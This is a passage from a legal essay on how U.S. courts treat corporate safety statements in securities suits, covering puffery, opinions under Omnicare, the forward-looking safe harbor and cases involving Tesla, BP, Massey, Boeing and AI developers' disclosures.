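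The company is in a weaker position if its engineers report in 2028 that the deadline is impossible and it keeps repeating the date, even though it still wants sprinklers on every ferry and may be working hard to install them. Ayres and Klass argue that people care about a promisor's intention because it indicates how likely the promisor is to perform. They propose that courts presume a stated intention to perform implies at least a 50% chance of success, unless the context suggests otherwise. An opium smoker's stated intention to quit, for example, implies a lower chance of success than a dutiful roommate's stated intention to do the dishes.

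A fixed presumption would suit contracts better than public goals, since nobody reads "we aim for zero accidents" as a claim that zero is more likely than not. A court doesn't need the presumption to decide the sprinkler case, though, because someone who knows a deadline is impossible can't honestly claim to be aiming to meet it, even if they hope to be only a little late.

### How courts have treated common verbs

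The words after the verb usually matter more than the verb. "Committed to" is ambiguous, because a company can be committed to a value or can have committed money to a project. The Second Circuit took the looser meaning in a 1996 case. A utility had told shareholders, in a report quoted in the opinion on FindLaw, that its new businesses demonstrated "our commitment to create earnings opportunities", and the court held that this was puffery. "Designed to" differs from the other verbs because it describes something's purpose and so implies that the thing exists. Goldman Sachs, for instance, said it had extensive procedures and controls "designed to identify and address conflicts of interest".

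| Verb | Claims that failed | Claims that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | UBS's general statements about integrity, with "aims to" and "wants to" (Second Circuit) | Coca-Cola's dated recycling targets, which expressed aims without using the verb (D.C. Court of Appeals) |
| Strive | UBS's statement that it "strove to comply" | None of the cases discussed here |
| Committed to | Uber's commitment to the safest ride, in *XYZ*; the utility's "commitment to create earnings opportunities" | Uber's commitment to improving its "already best in class" safety, in *L.A. Taxi*; Coca-Cola's commitment to a "World Without Waste" |
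| Designed to | None of the cases discussed here | Goldman Sachs's controls for conflicts of interest, which Judge Crotty twice refused to treat as puffery |
| Will | Assurances about future roads and snow removal, without proof of an intention to break them (*Edelman v. Buchanan*) | The insurer's statement that its shares "will continue to be listed" (Mondaq) |

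## "We believe" and "we expect": opinions and predictions

A ferry company can write about safety as an opinion ("We believe our ferries are safe") or a prediction ("We expect to fit sprinklers on all forty ferries by June") rather than as a promise or an aim. Companies sued over such sentences often plead puffery, but the law also has a separate defense for each kind. These defenses can protect a sentence that is specific and plainly important to investors, such as the one about sprinklers, but they depend more than puffery does on what the speaker knew.

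### What an opinion implies

The Supreme Court set out the rules for statements of opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents. In the registration statement for a stock offering, it wrote that "we believe" its contracts complied with federal and state law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the stock then sued under Section 11, which does not require intent to deceive. They disclaimed any allegation of fraud.

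The Sixth Circuit let the funds proceed because they alleged that Omnicare's opinion was objectively false. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that this reasoning confused opinions with facts. A person who says "the coffee is hot" expresses certainty, while one who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that it might not be. A sincere opinion is therefore not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

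An opinion can still be actionable in three ways. Suppose an AI developer writes "We believe our safeguards are adequate" when nobody has tested them.

The opinion is false if the developer does not hold it. Learned Hand made the same point about sellers' opinions in 1918. But the lack of testing does not prove insincerity, since a developer can easily believe in untested safeguards. The investors would need evidence such as an email in which the chief executive called the safeguards useless.

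The sentence may also contain an embedded statement of fact. Kagan imagined a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack. If competitors have the technology, she has misstated a fact, even if she sincerely believes her televisions have the highest resolution. The developer's sentence contains no such statement, but it would if it began "Based on our tests, we believe".

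Finally, an opinion can mislead people about its basis. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, as an investor would expect it to have done. An investor who reads that a developer believes in its safeguards would similarly expect its engineers to have tried to defeat them. If they didn't, that is the best argument against the developer, and under Section 11 it could succeed even if everyone at the company sincerely believed in the safeguards.

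Kagan limited this argument in several ways. Investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion, so a developer need not report one junior tester's doubts if six senior colleagues were satisfied. The surrounding text also matters, so the sentence would mislead nobody if the next one said that testing had not begun. Investors who sue must also identify a specific fact that the company left out. They cannot merely allege that the company had no reasonable basis for its view, though before discovery they may have little else to allege.

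The developer could still argue that "adequate" is puffery, because the word does not specify what the safeguards are adequate against. Kagan treated puffery as a separate question, and said the claim about television resolution was "not mere puffery" because anyone could verify it. "We believe our safeguards will stop a novice from obtaining instructions for making nerve gas" is as much an opinion as the original sentence, but it contains a claim that a court could test.

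*Omnicare* might have helped Ford's investors challenge the three remarks that the Sixth Circuit treated as opinions. The investors could have argued that the speakers lacked the basis a listener would have expected, though they would still have had to plead scienter.

### The safe harbor, step by step

Congress created the safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that it was meant to encourage companies acting in good faith to share their projections. The rule for suits under the Securities Exchange Act is in the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*. A nearly identical provision, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers suits under the Securities Act, including those over offering documents. A court can work through the rule in this order:

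1. **Is this a private suit against a company that already files public reports with the SEC?** The safe harbor also covers people speaking for such a company, but it does not apply to the SEC's own cases or to suits under consumer protection law.
2. **Is the statement forward-looking?** The definition covers financial projections, management's "plans and objectives" for future operations, including products and services, and the assumptions behind them. "We will test every model before release" is a plan. "We test every model before release" is not.
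3. **Does an exclusion apply?** Congress excluded initial public offerings, tender offers, financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, and several other kinds of document and transaction. A company also loses the safe harbor for three years after certain criminal convictions or antifraud orders.
4. **Did the company label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements"?** These must identify important factors that could make the results differ. On an earnings call, an executive can refer listeners to a written document for the details.
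5. **If not, can the investors prove actual knowledge?** They must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. If the company itself made the statement, an executive officer must have made or approved it with that knowledge.

The company needs to win on only one of the last two questions. It also wins if the statement is immaterial, so a prediction vague enough to be puffery needs no warning.

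A warning that "AI is a fast-moving field and results may differ" could accompany any developer's forecast, so it gives investors no information about this one. A more specific warning, such as "This schedule requires twenty testers, and we have hired four," identifies a factor that could delay the work. Because the statute directs courts to consider such warnings on a motion to dismiss, a company can use them to get a case dismissed before the investors see any internal documents.

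Several appeals courts have read the statute to mean that meaningful warnings protect a company even if its executives knew the forecast was false. This reading should rarely protect a company that lies, because it is hard to write a meaningful warning about a forecast while concealing the reason it will fail.

The actual-knowledge requirement probably protects more bad forecasts. Recklessness is enough for scienter in an ordinary securities fraud case, but not for forecasts covered by the safe harbor. If a developer's safety team knows that a testing deadline is impossible and the executive who announces it does not, the safe harbor protects the company, which gives the executive one less reason to ask the team.

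### Warning of something that has already happened

A ferry company that warns "our hulls could leak" while its crew is bailing out water misleads passengers, who will take "could" to mean that the hulls are sound so far. The warning also fails the test for the safe harbor because it doesn't disclose the existing leak, the factor most likely to make the company's forecast wrong. In any case, the safe harbor does not cover a false impression about the present.

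The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to Facebook in 2023. The company had warned investors that third parties could improperly access users' data when, according to the complaint, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The court let investors sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

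Other judges have been less willing to treat a warning as a misstatement. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that warnings concern what may happen, not what has already happened. That reasoning might stop investors from suing over the sentence about leaky hulls, but it would not make the sentence a meaningful warning to accompany a forecast of a trouble-free year.

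### Plans that a company has dropped

The last section left open what happens if the ferry company cancels its sprinklers and says nothing. The safe harbor does not settle this. It creates no duty to update a forward-looking statement, but appeals courts differ on whether such a duty exists elsewhere in securities law.

The Second Circuit recognized a narrow duty to update in a 1993 case against Time Warner. The company had said publicly that it was looking for partners to help reduce its debt, then began considering a sale of new stock on terms that would hurt existing shareholders. The court held that a company that announces a goal and a way of reaching it may have to disclose an alternative once it is seriously considering one. In a 1995 case against the engine maker Cummins, the Seventh Circuit rejected a duty to update forecasts. It judged a statement by what was true when the company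 made it, so later events could not make an honest forecast fraudulent.

If a developer announces that outside experts will test every new model and later ends the program without saying so, investors suing in New York could argue that the plan was specific and that the company had to disclose the change. Investors suing in Chicago would probably need a later statement that repeated the plan. If the old announcement is still on the company's website, they might argue that the company is repeating it every day. The company would answer that a dated document describes its plans as of that date.

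The Seventh Circuit's rule is easier to follow, since a company does not have to monitor everything it has ever predicted. But the rule treats a company's plans like predictions about events outside its control, even though the company controls its plans and knows immediately when it has dropped one. The narrower duty in *Time Warner* fits abandoned plans better.

### Tesla's timetable

These defenses worked well for Tesla in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, which a federal trial court in California dismissed. Investors had sued over what the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said between 2019 and 2023 about the safety and abilities of Tesla's driving software and when it would drive without human help. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) reports that the court held projected launch dates to be forward-looking and "superhuman" to be vague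 optimism. But the court considered Tesla's statements that safety "bears out in the statistics", and its references to "objective numbers" about the low likelihood of injury, specific enough to be actionable.

The investors still had to show that the specific statements were false. Musk had said that the cars could complete drives without intervention. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) reports that, in a September 2024 ruling, the court found no specific facts from the time of his statement showing that they could not. A confidential witness claimed that Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew Musk was exaggerating, but the court thought this claim was too vague.

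The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc.* (2025) without relying on the safe harbor. Because Tesla required "a fully attentive driver", the judges took Musk's safety claims to mean that a driver with the software was safer than a driver without it. They said he had never claimed that the software drove more safely than a person. The investors' evidence about the software's defects did not contradict the claim as the judges read it.

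At least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, so the judges applied *Omnicare*. They found that the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved his own dates, and they rejected the other ways of challenging an opinion in one sentence. Yet Tesla had told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". An investor who hears a date from a chief executive might assume that it came from an engineering schedule rather than from his extending a trend. A better-supported complaint could have used that difference more effectively.

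The judges also held that Tesla's warnings of possible delay weakened any inference of scienter, because the company had described the technology as "highly complex" and constantly changing. Warnings can therefore help a company in a fraud case even when the safe harbor does not apply. They are fairly weak evidence of honesty, though, since someone who knows a date is impossible can still warn that it might slip.

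The investors argued that Tesla's earlier settlement with the SEC triggered the safe harbor's exclusion for antifraud orders, but the judges left that question open because they did not need to decide it. Their decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the panel refused to rehear the case.

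### GitLab's beliefs

In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc.* (2025), another judge in the same California district dismissed a suit over a software company's claims about its AI tools. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, attribute the result partly to GitLab's repeated use of "we believe", "we think" and "we feel", which the court took as signs of optimism rather than verifiable fact. They call such phrases "an effective defensive tool".

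Pao and his colleagues are lawyers at Cooley, a firm that advises companies, and their account gives reason to doubt that the phrases mattered so much. The investors relied on three former employees who complained of performance gaps but did not identify any feature that fell short. Without such an example, the suit would probably have failed even if GitLab had never used the word "believe". The dismissal was also not final. Corso (2025), in *Judge Tosses GitLab Investors' AI Hype Suit*, reports that the judge gave the investors another chance to show how the technology was deficient.

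Courts may also confuse the opinion defense with the puffery defense. "We believe" makes a statement an opinion, but it does not make it vague. Kagan's television executive could say "I believe" and still be liable if she knew that her company's screens had only the second-highest resolution. A court that treated "I believe" as a sign of puffery would not hold her liable, because puffery is immaterial whatever the speaker knew.

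Suits over statements about what an AI system does now have sometimes fared better. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a suit against the lender Upstart in which a federal court in Ohio dismissed a claim over the boast that its AI model was "fairly magical" but allowed one about the model's "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores. In a suit over General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, a Michigan court allowed a claim over "Level 4 autonomy", a term that an engineering society defines, according to Pao and his colleagues. Law360 counts nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related securities suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and the company won at least part of each.

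### Stock offerings by AI developers

Tesla and GitLab were public companies when they made their statements, but the best-known specialist AI developers were private until recently. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement for an initial public offering (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared it effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

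OpenAI submitted a confidential draft IPO filing in June without deciding when to go public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says the offering is expected in the first half of 2027. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, owns a third developer, xAI.

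| Developer | Position in early December 2026 | Is the safe harbor available for its predictions about safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public since November 2026 | Not for those it made as a private company or in connection with its offering; generally yes for later ones |
| OpenAI | Private, with a draft registration statement | No |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, public since June 2026 | As for Anthropic, but from June |
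| Google | Owned by Alphabet, a public company for many years | Generally yes |

A developer's older safety documents are therefore outside the safe harbor, either because the company published them before it had to file reports with the SEC or because it published them in connection with its offering. The statute does not define "in connection with", and the excluded period may continue after trading begins. Anthropic, for example, gave its underwriters 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, so plaintiffs could dispute whether the safe harbor covers a prediction it made in those weeks.

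The exclusion does not make every missed prediction actionable. Before 1995, judges had developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. That doctrine still applies to initial public offerings, and so does *Omnicare*, since it concerned an offering document. But the company loses the rule that investors must prove actual knowledge. If a prospectus says "we expect to finish safety testing before each release" and nobody has planned the testing, a buyer suing under Section 11 can argue that the company had no basis for its expectation.

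Under Section 11, courts judge each part of a registration statement as of the day it became effective. If a company drops a safety plan after filing the document but before that day, it has to correct the document, even if the court recognizes no general duty to update. Dropping the plan a week after the effective date would not make the document inaccurate for Section 11 purposes. Section 11 does not cover a safety framework that appears only on the company's website.

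Anthropic's IPO filing opens with a letter in which the founders say they believe AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" (TechSpot, *Anthropic files to go public, and it could be the biggest IPO*, 2026), a statement investors could hardly sue over. The commentator Mowshowitz thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If so, investors would more likely sue over risks the company understated than over safety it overstated. But the filing does warn investors about AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). How much such a warning protects any developer depends on whether it also discloses serious incidents that have already occurred.

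## Statements about procedures already in place

A company has fewer defenses when it describes a safety measure it already uses or a result it has already achieved than when it predicts a safer future or says it believes in its safeguards. Descriptions of existing measures and past results can usually be checked against records. If a ferry company writes "We inspect every hull each month" but skipped the March inspections, its log can help show that the statement is false. Plaintiffs have done relatively well with these statements, but they still often lose because they can't show what the speaker knew.

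### Massey's injury rate

Massey Energy, a coal company based in Virginia, advertised a new commitment to safety after a fire killed two of its miners in 2006. It told investors that its formula for success put safety first, production second and measurement third. In a 2008 press release, it said that "safety first" was "not just a slogan". On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The stock fell 11.4% the next day, and investors sued.

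Massey's main evidence of improvement was its rate of nonfatal injuries that force someone to miss work or take on restricted duties, a standard industry measure. The rate is the number of such injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours employees worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 2 means roughly two such injuries a year for every hundred full-time workers.

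Massey reported rates of 2.05 for 2007, 1.93 for 2008 and 1.67 for 2009. In September 2010 it admitted that the correct figures were 2.63, 2.52 and 2.33. The rate had still fallen, but by 11% instead of 19%. Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures. Miners told Congress that the company discouraged injured workers from filling out the paperwork and paid some of them to sit in the bathhouse or stay home.

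The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss the claim over these figures in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012). Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had shown shareholders the falling rate, and the company had told investors that a safe mine was a profitable mine. Massey could not credibly argue that investors had no interest in the rate after presenting it to them as a measure of its success.

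The court also rejected a puffery defense for Massey's claim to be a "recognized industry leader in safety". Unlike the taxi companies that challenged Uber's "industry-leading" background checks, Massey's investors had injury figures for the industry. They alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country. In 2009, regulators took 7.03 serious enforcement actions per 1,000 hours spent inspecting Massey's large underground mines, compared with a national average of 2.95.

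Massey warned in its annual reports that safety violations "occur from time to time". Upper Big Branch alone received more than 500 citations in the year before the explosion, and in 2009 regulators issued 61 orders withdrawing miners from parts of the mine. The court thought the phrase "from time to time", though vague, was inconsistent on its face with that record.

The ruling is less convincing about slogans. The court let investors sue over statements such as the claim that safety was "job one every day", partly because Massey had tied safety to its productivity and success. The judges in the JPMorgan case had rejected a similar argument, reasoning that a statement is not important just because its subject is. The slogan is also hard to distinguish from Ford's "quality comes first". The best argument for the investors is that Massey presented the slogan together with the injury rate and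 asked people to take the slogan literally.

Massey argued that its statements could not have misled anyone, because regulators published its violations on their website. Courts accept this defense only if the truth reached investors with enough force to counteract the company's statements, and the court could not decide that on a motion to dismiss. In any case, the website would not have revealed that Massey's guards allegedly warned miners when an inspector arrived so that the miners could fix or hide violations.

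The investors also had to show what Massey's leaders knew. To settle a lawsuit over the 2006 deaths, the company had agreed to give a committee of directors reports on accidents and compliance, so the directors had the information to question the injury rate. Blankenship's pay depended partly on that rate. The court conceded that the defendants might not have known about the reporting lapses, but it found an intent to mislead more likely.

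The company that had bought Massey settled the suit for $265 million. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of charges that he had deceived investors and the SEC about Massey's compliance. Prosecutors had to prove those charges beyond a reasonable doubt, while the investors had only needed to plead a strong inference.

### BP's progress reports

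After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, to review its safety procedures. The panel published ten recommendations in January 2007, and over the next three years BP told investors how well it was carrying them out. On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The accident killed eleven workers, sank the Deepwater Horizon rig and spilled more than four million barrels of oil.

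In February 2012, Judge Keith Ellison of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on 46 groups of statements in *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*. The table gives his view of six of BP's claims.

| BP's words | What investors alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our number one priority" | BP expanded deepwater drilling without adequate procedures | Too vague on its own |
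| "Making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel" | The disaster repeated earlier failures of oversight, training and maintenance | Actionable |
| BP could recover about 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day | Seven weeks after the blowout, it was recovering 15,000 | Adequately alleged to be false |
| BP "does not tolerate retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns" | It fired an engineer who had reported out-of-date designs on another rig | Adequately alleged to be false, but the speaker's knowledge was not |
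| Its new management system ensured a "consistently high standard worldwide" | BP followed looser rules in the Gulf than in Norway or Canada | Too vague |
| "We document and rigorously follow procedures for safe and effective operating" | BP retaliated against people who reported missing documentation | Adequately alleged to be false; BP had not specifically contested it |

Ellison held that general claims of "progress" were "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable" to matter to investors, quoting an earlier ruling in a suit against Bridgestone, the maker of the Ford Explorer's tires. He treated claims of progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations differently because the panel had supplied something to measure that progress against. The panel had also asked BP to report its progress publicly.

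This standard was looser than Ellison suggested. The recommendation he relied on most was that BP's leaders should match their message about safety with their policies and actions, which is not easy to measure. The panel also wrote most of its advice for BP's American refineries, so BP could have followed much of it and still drilled carelessly. But BP's claim of progress on all the recommendations "across the group" weakens that objection.

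Ellison also gave a lot of weight to the similarity between the 2010 disaster and BP's earlier accidents, which he thought raised a genuine question about whether BP had made the progress it claimed. But a company can make progress and still have a terrible accident. The investors had stronger evidence against the spill plan, because the man it listed as BP's wildlife expert had died several years before BP filed it.

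The investors' challenge to the management system failed in 2012 because they complained that its rules were too lax, when BP had never said that it would apply the strictest rules in the world everywhere. Ellison noted that they did not allege that BP had failed to put the system into effect, or that the system did not apply to all of BP's operations.

The investors made a stronger argument in their amended complaint, alleging that BP's system did not cover rigs that it leased. The Deepwater Horizon was one of these and belonged to a contractor, Transocean. In February 2013 Ellison let them proceed on 19 of 29 alleged misrepresentations, according to CPM (2013), a law firm on the investors' side. Stoll Berne's *Securities class action against BP allowed to proceed* describes the surviving claims as concerning the "success and scope" of BP's safety efforts, along with its ability to respond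 to a spill.

Most of BP's investors recovered nothing for the statements about safety procedures. Ellison refused to let people who had bought before the explosion sue as a class, because they had no workable way to calculate damages. He certified a class of people who bought after it, when BP was giving low estimates of the spill. BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production had put the leak at 1,000 barrels a day when an internal document gave a "best guess" of 5,758. BP settled with that class for $175 million in 2016.

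### SolarWinds and its passwords

Companies' assurances about security against hackers raise the same questions. SolarWinds sold software that businesses and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, an attack the US government later attributed to Russian intelligence. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in 2023.

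SolarWinds posted a "Security Statement" on its website saying that it enforced the use of complex passwords and gave employees access only to the sensitive data they needed. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need, and that one of its passwords was "solarwinds123". The SEC also cited internal presentations in which Brown warned that the company's critical assets were vulnerable.

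In *SEC v. SolarWinds Corp.* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan let the fraud claim over the company's Security Statement go forward. SolarWinds objected that it had written the statement for customers, but Engelmayer answered that investors could read it too, since it was on a public website. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's commitment to security, because that praise was too general for an investor to rely on. He also dismissed the claims over what SolarWinds said after it discovered the attack, because he thought those claims relied on hindsight.

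SolarWinds's blog posts and its Security Statement covered the same subject and largely the same period. Evidence that the company neglected security would have made the blog posts insincere, but it contradicted the specific claims in the Security Statement.

The SEC permanently dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The agency said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. SolarWinds had maintained that the statement was true and that the SEC had mistaken isolated lapses for a lack of controls. That argument is serious, because a company that says it enforces complex passwords does not guarantee that every password will be complex. But if there are enough exceptions, the company is not enforcing its policy. Engelmayer's ruling does not settle how many exceptions would make such a claim false.

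### What Boeing knew, and when

In March 2026, Judge Manish Shah of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on 341 Boeing statements that investors had challenged. The company made them after two 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and before and after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024. Shah let the investors proceed on 25 of the statements, some only in part.

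Shah dismissed nearly all of Boeing's general language about safety. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, had responded to the first crash by saying the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Shah held that only an unreasonable investor would find such statements meaningful, since everyone knew a plane had just crashed.

This is debatable, because investors especially want to know whether a plane is safe after one has crashed. The investors showed that analysts had repeated Boeing's assurances. They also quoted the head of an aviation consulting firm, a former pilot, who said he would fly on a 737 MAX "tomorrow without hesitation". But his stated reason was Boeing's explanation of how pilots could handle the problem, which supports Shah's view that the explanation mattered more than the general assurance.

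That explanation concerned software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when it detected that the plane might stall. In the first crash, a faulty sensor set it off more than twenty times in ten minutes. Boeing told flight crews they could respond to faulty sensor readings by following existing procedures. According to the complaint, its own Safety Review Board had already concluded that pilots would not know how to respond if MCAS activated repeatedly. In the second crash, the pilots tried to follow Boeing's procedures and could not regain control.

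In 2023 Shah had already held that the statements about existing procedures were materially misleading, but he dismissed the claims because the investors had not adequately pleaded scienter. The investors then alleged that Muilenburg received daily briefings on the internal investigation and helped prepare the bulletin that Boeing sent to flight crews on November 6, 2018. Boeing's chief engineer allegedly knew that day that there was "no way" for pilots to control part of the system. With these added allegations, Shah let the claims over the same statements proceed.

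The investors had less success challenging Boeing's statements under its next chief executive, David Calhoun. Boeing announced new safety initiatives, new reporting structures and a strict policy against retaliation. Whistleblowers said after the 2024 accident that little had changed, and that managers still took shortcuts and punished people who complained. Shah agreed that Boeing's statements were materially misleading to the extent that it had carried out the changes "in name only", reasoning that investors would want to see real changes after two crashes.

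These claims still failed because the investors did not allege facts showing that Calhoun or the other executives knew about the problems when they spoke. The investors pointed out that the executives had publicly taken responsibility for safety and claimed to be monitoring it closely, but Shah thought this too vague. Regulators had found that workers were ignoring approved processes and failing to keep proper records, which suggested to him that the processes existed and that senior managers had little sign that workers weren't following them.

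Some of Boeing's other statements failed for different reasons:

- Boeing said that it "will strive to eliminate" traveled work, meaning work that crews finish after a plane has moved down the line. Such work led to the 2024 accident, when a crew making a late repair left out four bolts. Shah held that the statement was aspirational.
- Calhoun described the plane's return to service as following "one of the most rigorous certification efforts in aviation history". Boeing officials had coached test pilots during that process, but a Senate report had revealed this a month earlier, so Shah held that investors would treat the boast as puffery.
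- Boeing's board published recommendations for improving safety. The investors called the announcement misleading but did not allege that Boeing had failed to carry the recommendations out.

Shah also rejected all roughly 250 statements that the investors added to their complaint about the 2024 accident, but every statement challenged in the separate Virginia suit over that accident survived. Investors with similar facts about the same company can therefore get opposite results before either court considers how to measure their losses.

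### What an AI system does

Courts have drawn similar distinctions in suits over descriptions of AI. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. *The New York Times* reported the next month that Cruise's staff intervened remotely in its cars' driving every 2.5 to 5 miles.

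The Michigan court that allowed the investors' claim over "Level 4 autonomy" also let them challenge the statement that Cruise had taken the "human out of the loop", but not the phrase "fully driverless". Remote assistance contradicts "human out of the loop", which suggests that nobody helps the car, but a car with no driver is still driverless if someone in an office helps it.

This reading fits the company's exact words, but many people would take "fully driverless" to mean that the car needed no human help. The phrase might be as risky as the other one if the FTC judged it by its net impression.

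A 2026 ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with presenting AI as a working product, which is also a claim about what exists when the claim is made. A company that says it is building a system to detect dangerous requests is describing a project, but if it says the system screens every request, customers and investors can ask for records of the screening.

### What the actionable statements have in common

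Nearly all the statements that survived in these cases describe the present or the past. Tense alone does not decide the matter, since "the 737 MAX is safe" is also in the present tense. But describing the present or the past rules out the defenses for aims and forecasts, including the safe harbor. Judges can interpret "forecast" broadly, however. Shah treated comments that Boeing was investing in safety and focused on it as forward-looking, although they seem to describe what the company was already doing.

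Most of the surviving statements also refer to something a court can look up, such as an injury rate, a password policy, a list of recommendations or a set of procedures for pilots. Shah borrowed a test from the Cigna case under which statements about compliance are puffery unless the company describes its mechanisms in "confident detail", so companies have another reason to stay vague.

Plaintiffs also need facts that contradict what the company said. Boeing's investors challenged its reports of how many planes it had built, arguing that it had reached those numbers by neglecting quality. Shah replied that this did not make the numbers wrong. The railroad Norfolk Southern had a similar defense because its specific statements were true. A plaintiff who thinks a safety procedure is inadequate has a weak case if the company described it accurately and followed it.

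The contrary facts must also have existed when the company spoke, and in a securities fraud case the speaker must have known or been reckless about them. Robert Malone, the head of BP's American business, told Congress in May 2007 that BP did not tolerate retaliation. The investors alleged that BP's ombudsman, who handled employees' complaints, had told him otherwise, but not until 2008. Judge Ellison dismissed the claims against Malone. The same evidence would have counted heavily against him if he had repeated the statement in 2009.

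Judges disagree about how much an executive's role proves about what he or she knew. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, had promised to focus on safety "like a laser" and later joked that he was bored with repeating the word. Judge Ellison reasoned that someone who had made himself the champion of safety reform either knew how the reform was going or was reckless not to find out. Boeing's investors made much the same argument about Calhoun, and Judge Shah rejected it.

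Ellison's approach gives executives a reason to check before they reassure people, while Shah's protects those whose subordinates hide problems from them. The approaches differ partly because BP's executives had allegedly received an internal document in December 2008 that warned of major safety concerns in the Gulf, and Boeing's investors had no comparable document addressed to Calhoun. But under Shah's approach, executives who announce a new safety process face less legal risk if they don't know whether anyone follows it.

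That protection applies only in fraud suits. Several of the claims against Boeing lacked only scienter, so claims over similar statements under Section 11 or most consumer protection laws might have gone forward.

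## General assurances and undisclosed facts

A *half-truth* is a statement that is literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. For example, a ferry company tells a half-truth if it writes that it carries a life jacket for every passenger but does not mention that half the jackets no longer float.

Investors often argue that even a vague assurance, such as "Safety is a way of life," is misleading if the company has just cut its inspections without disclosing it. Two federal courts reached opposite results when investors made this kind of argument against the same railroad.

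### Half-truths and silence

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulfur oil was declining, and its stock fell 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued for fraud, arguing that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income.

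In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking this disclosure requirement does not by itself support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), an SEC antifraud rule. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the rule covers lies and half-truths but not *pure omissions*, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special significance. An investor suing under this rule must therefore identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements itself. Section 11, by contrast, lets investors sue if a registration statement leaves out a fact that the law required it to include.

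If the ferry company had said nothing about safety, its investors would have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). Most companies have published statements about safety, so the investors will look for one that was misleading without the undisclosed fact.

The wording of the rule helps investors. It forbids a company to omit a material fact needed to keep its statements from misleading people, but it does not expressly require the statements themselves to be material. The company can answer that a sentence that conveys nothing definite cannot give anyone a false belief, whatever it leaves out. It can add that nearly every company praises its own safety. If such praise obliged a company to disclose every hazard, investors could turn almost any pure omission into a half-truth, and the Supreme Court's distinction between the two would mean very little.

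The company's answer is convincing for "safety is a way of life", which a company could say whatever the hazard, but less convincing for "we take great care of our life jackets". The second statement is also vague, but a reader who later learned the facts about the life jackets would know exactly how it had been misleading.

### Seven statements from Norfolk Southern

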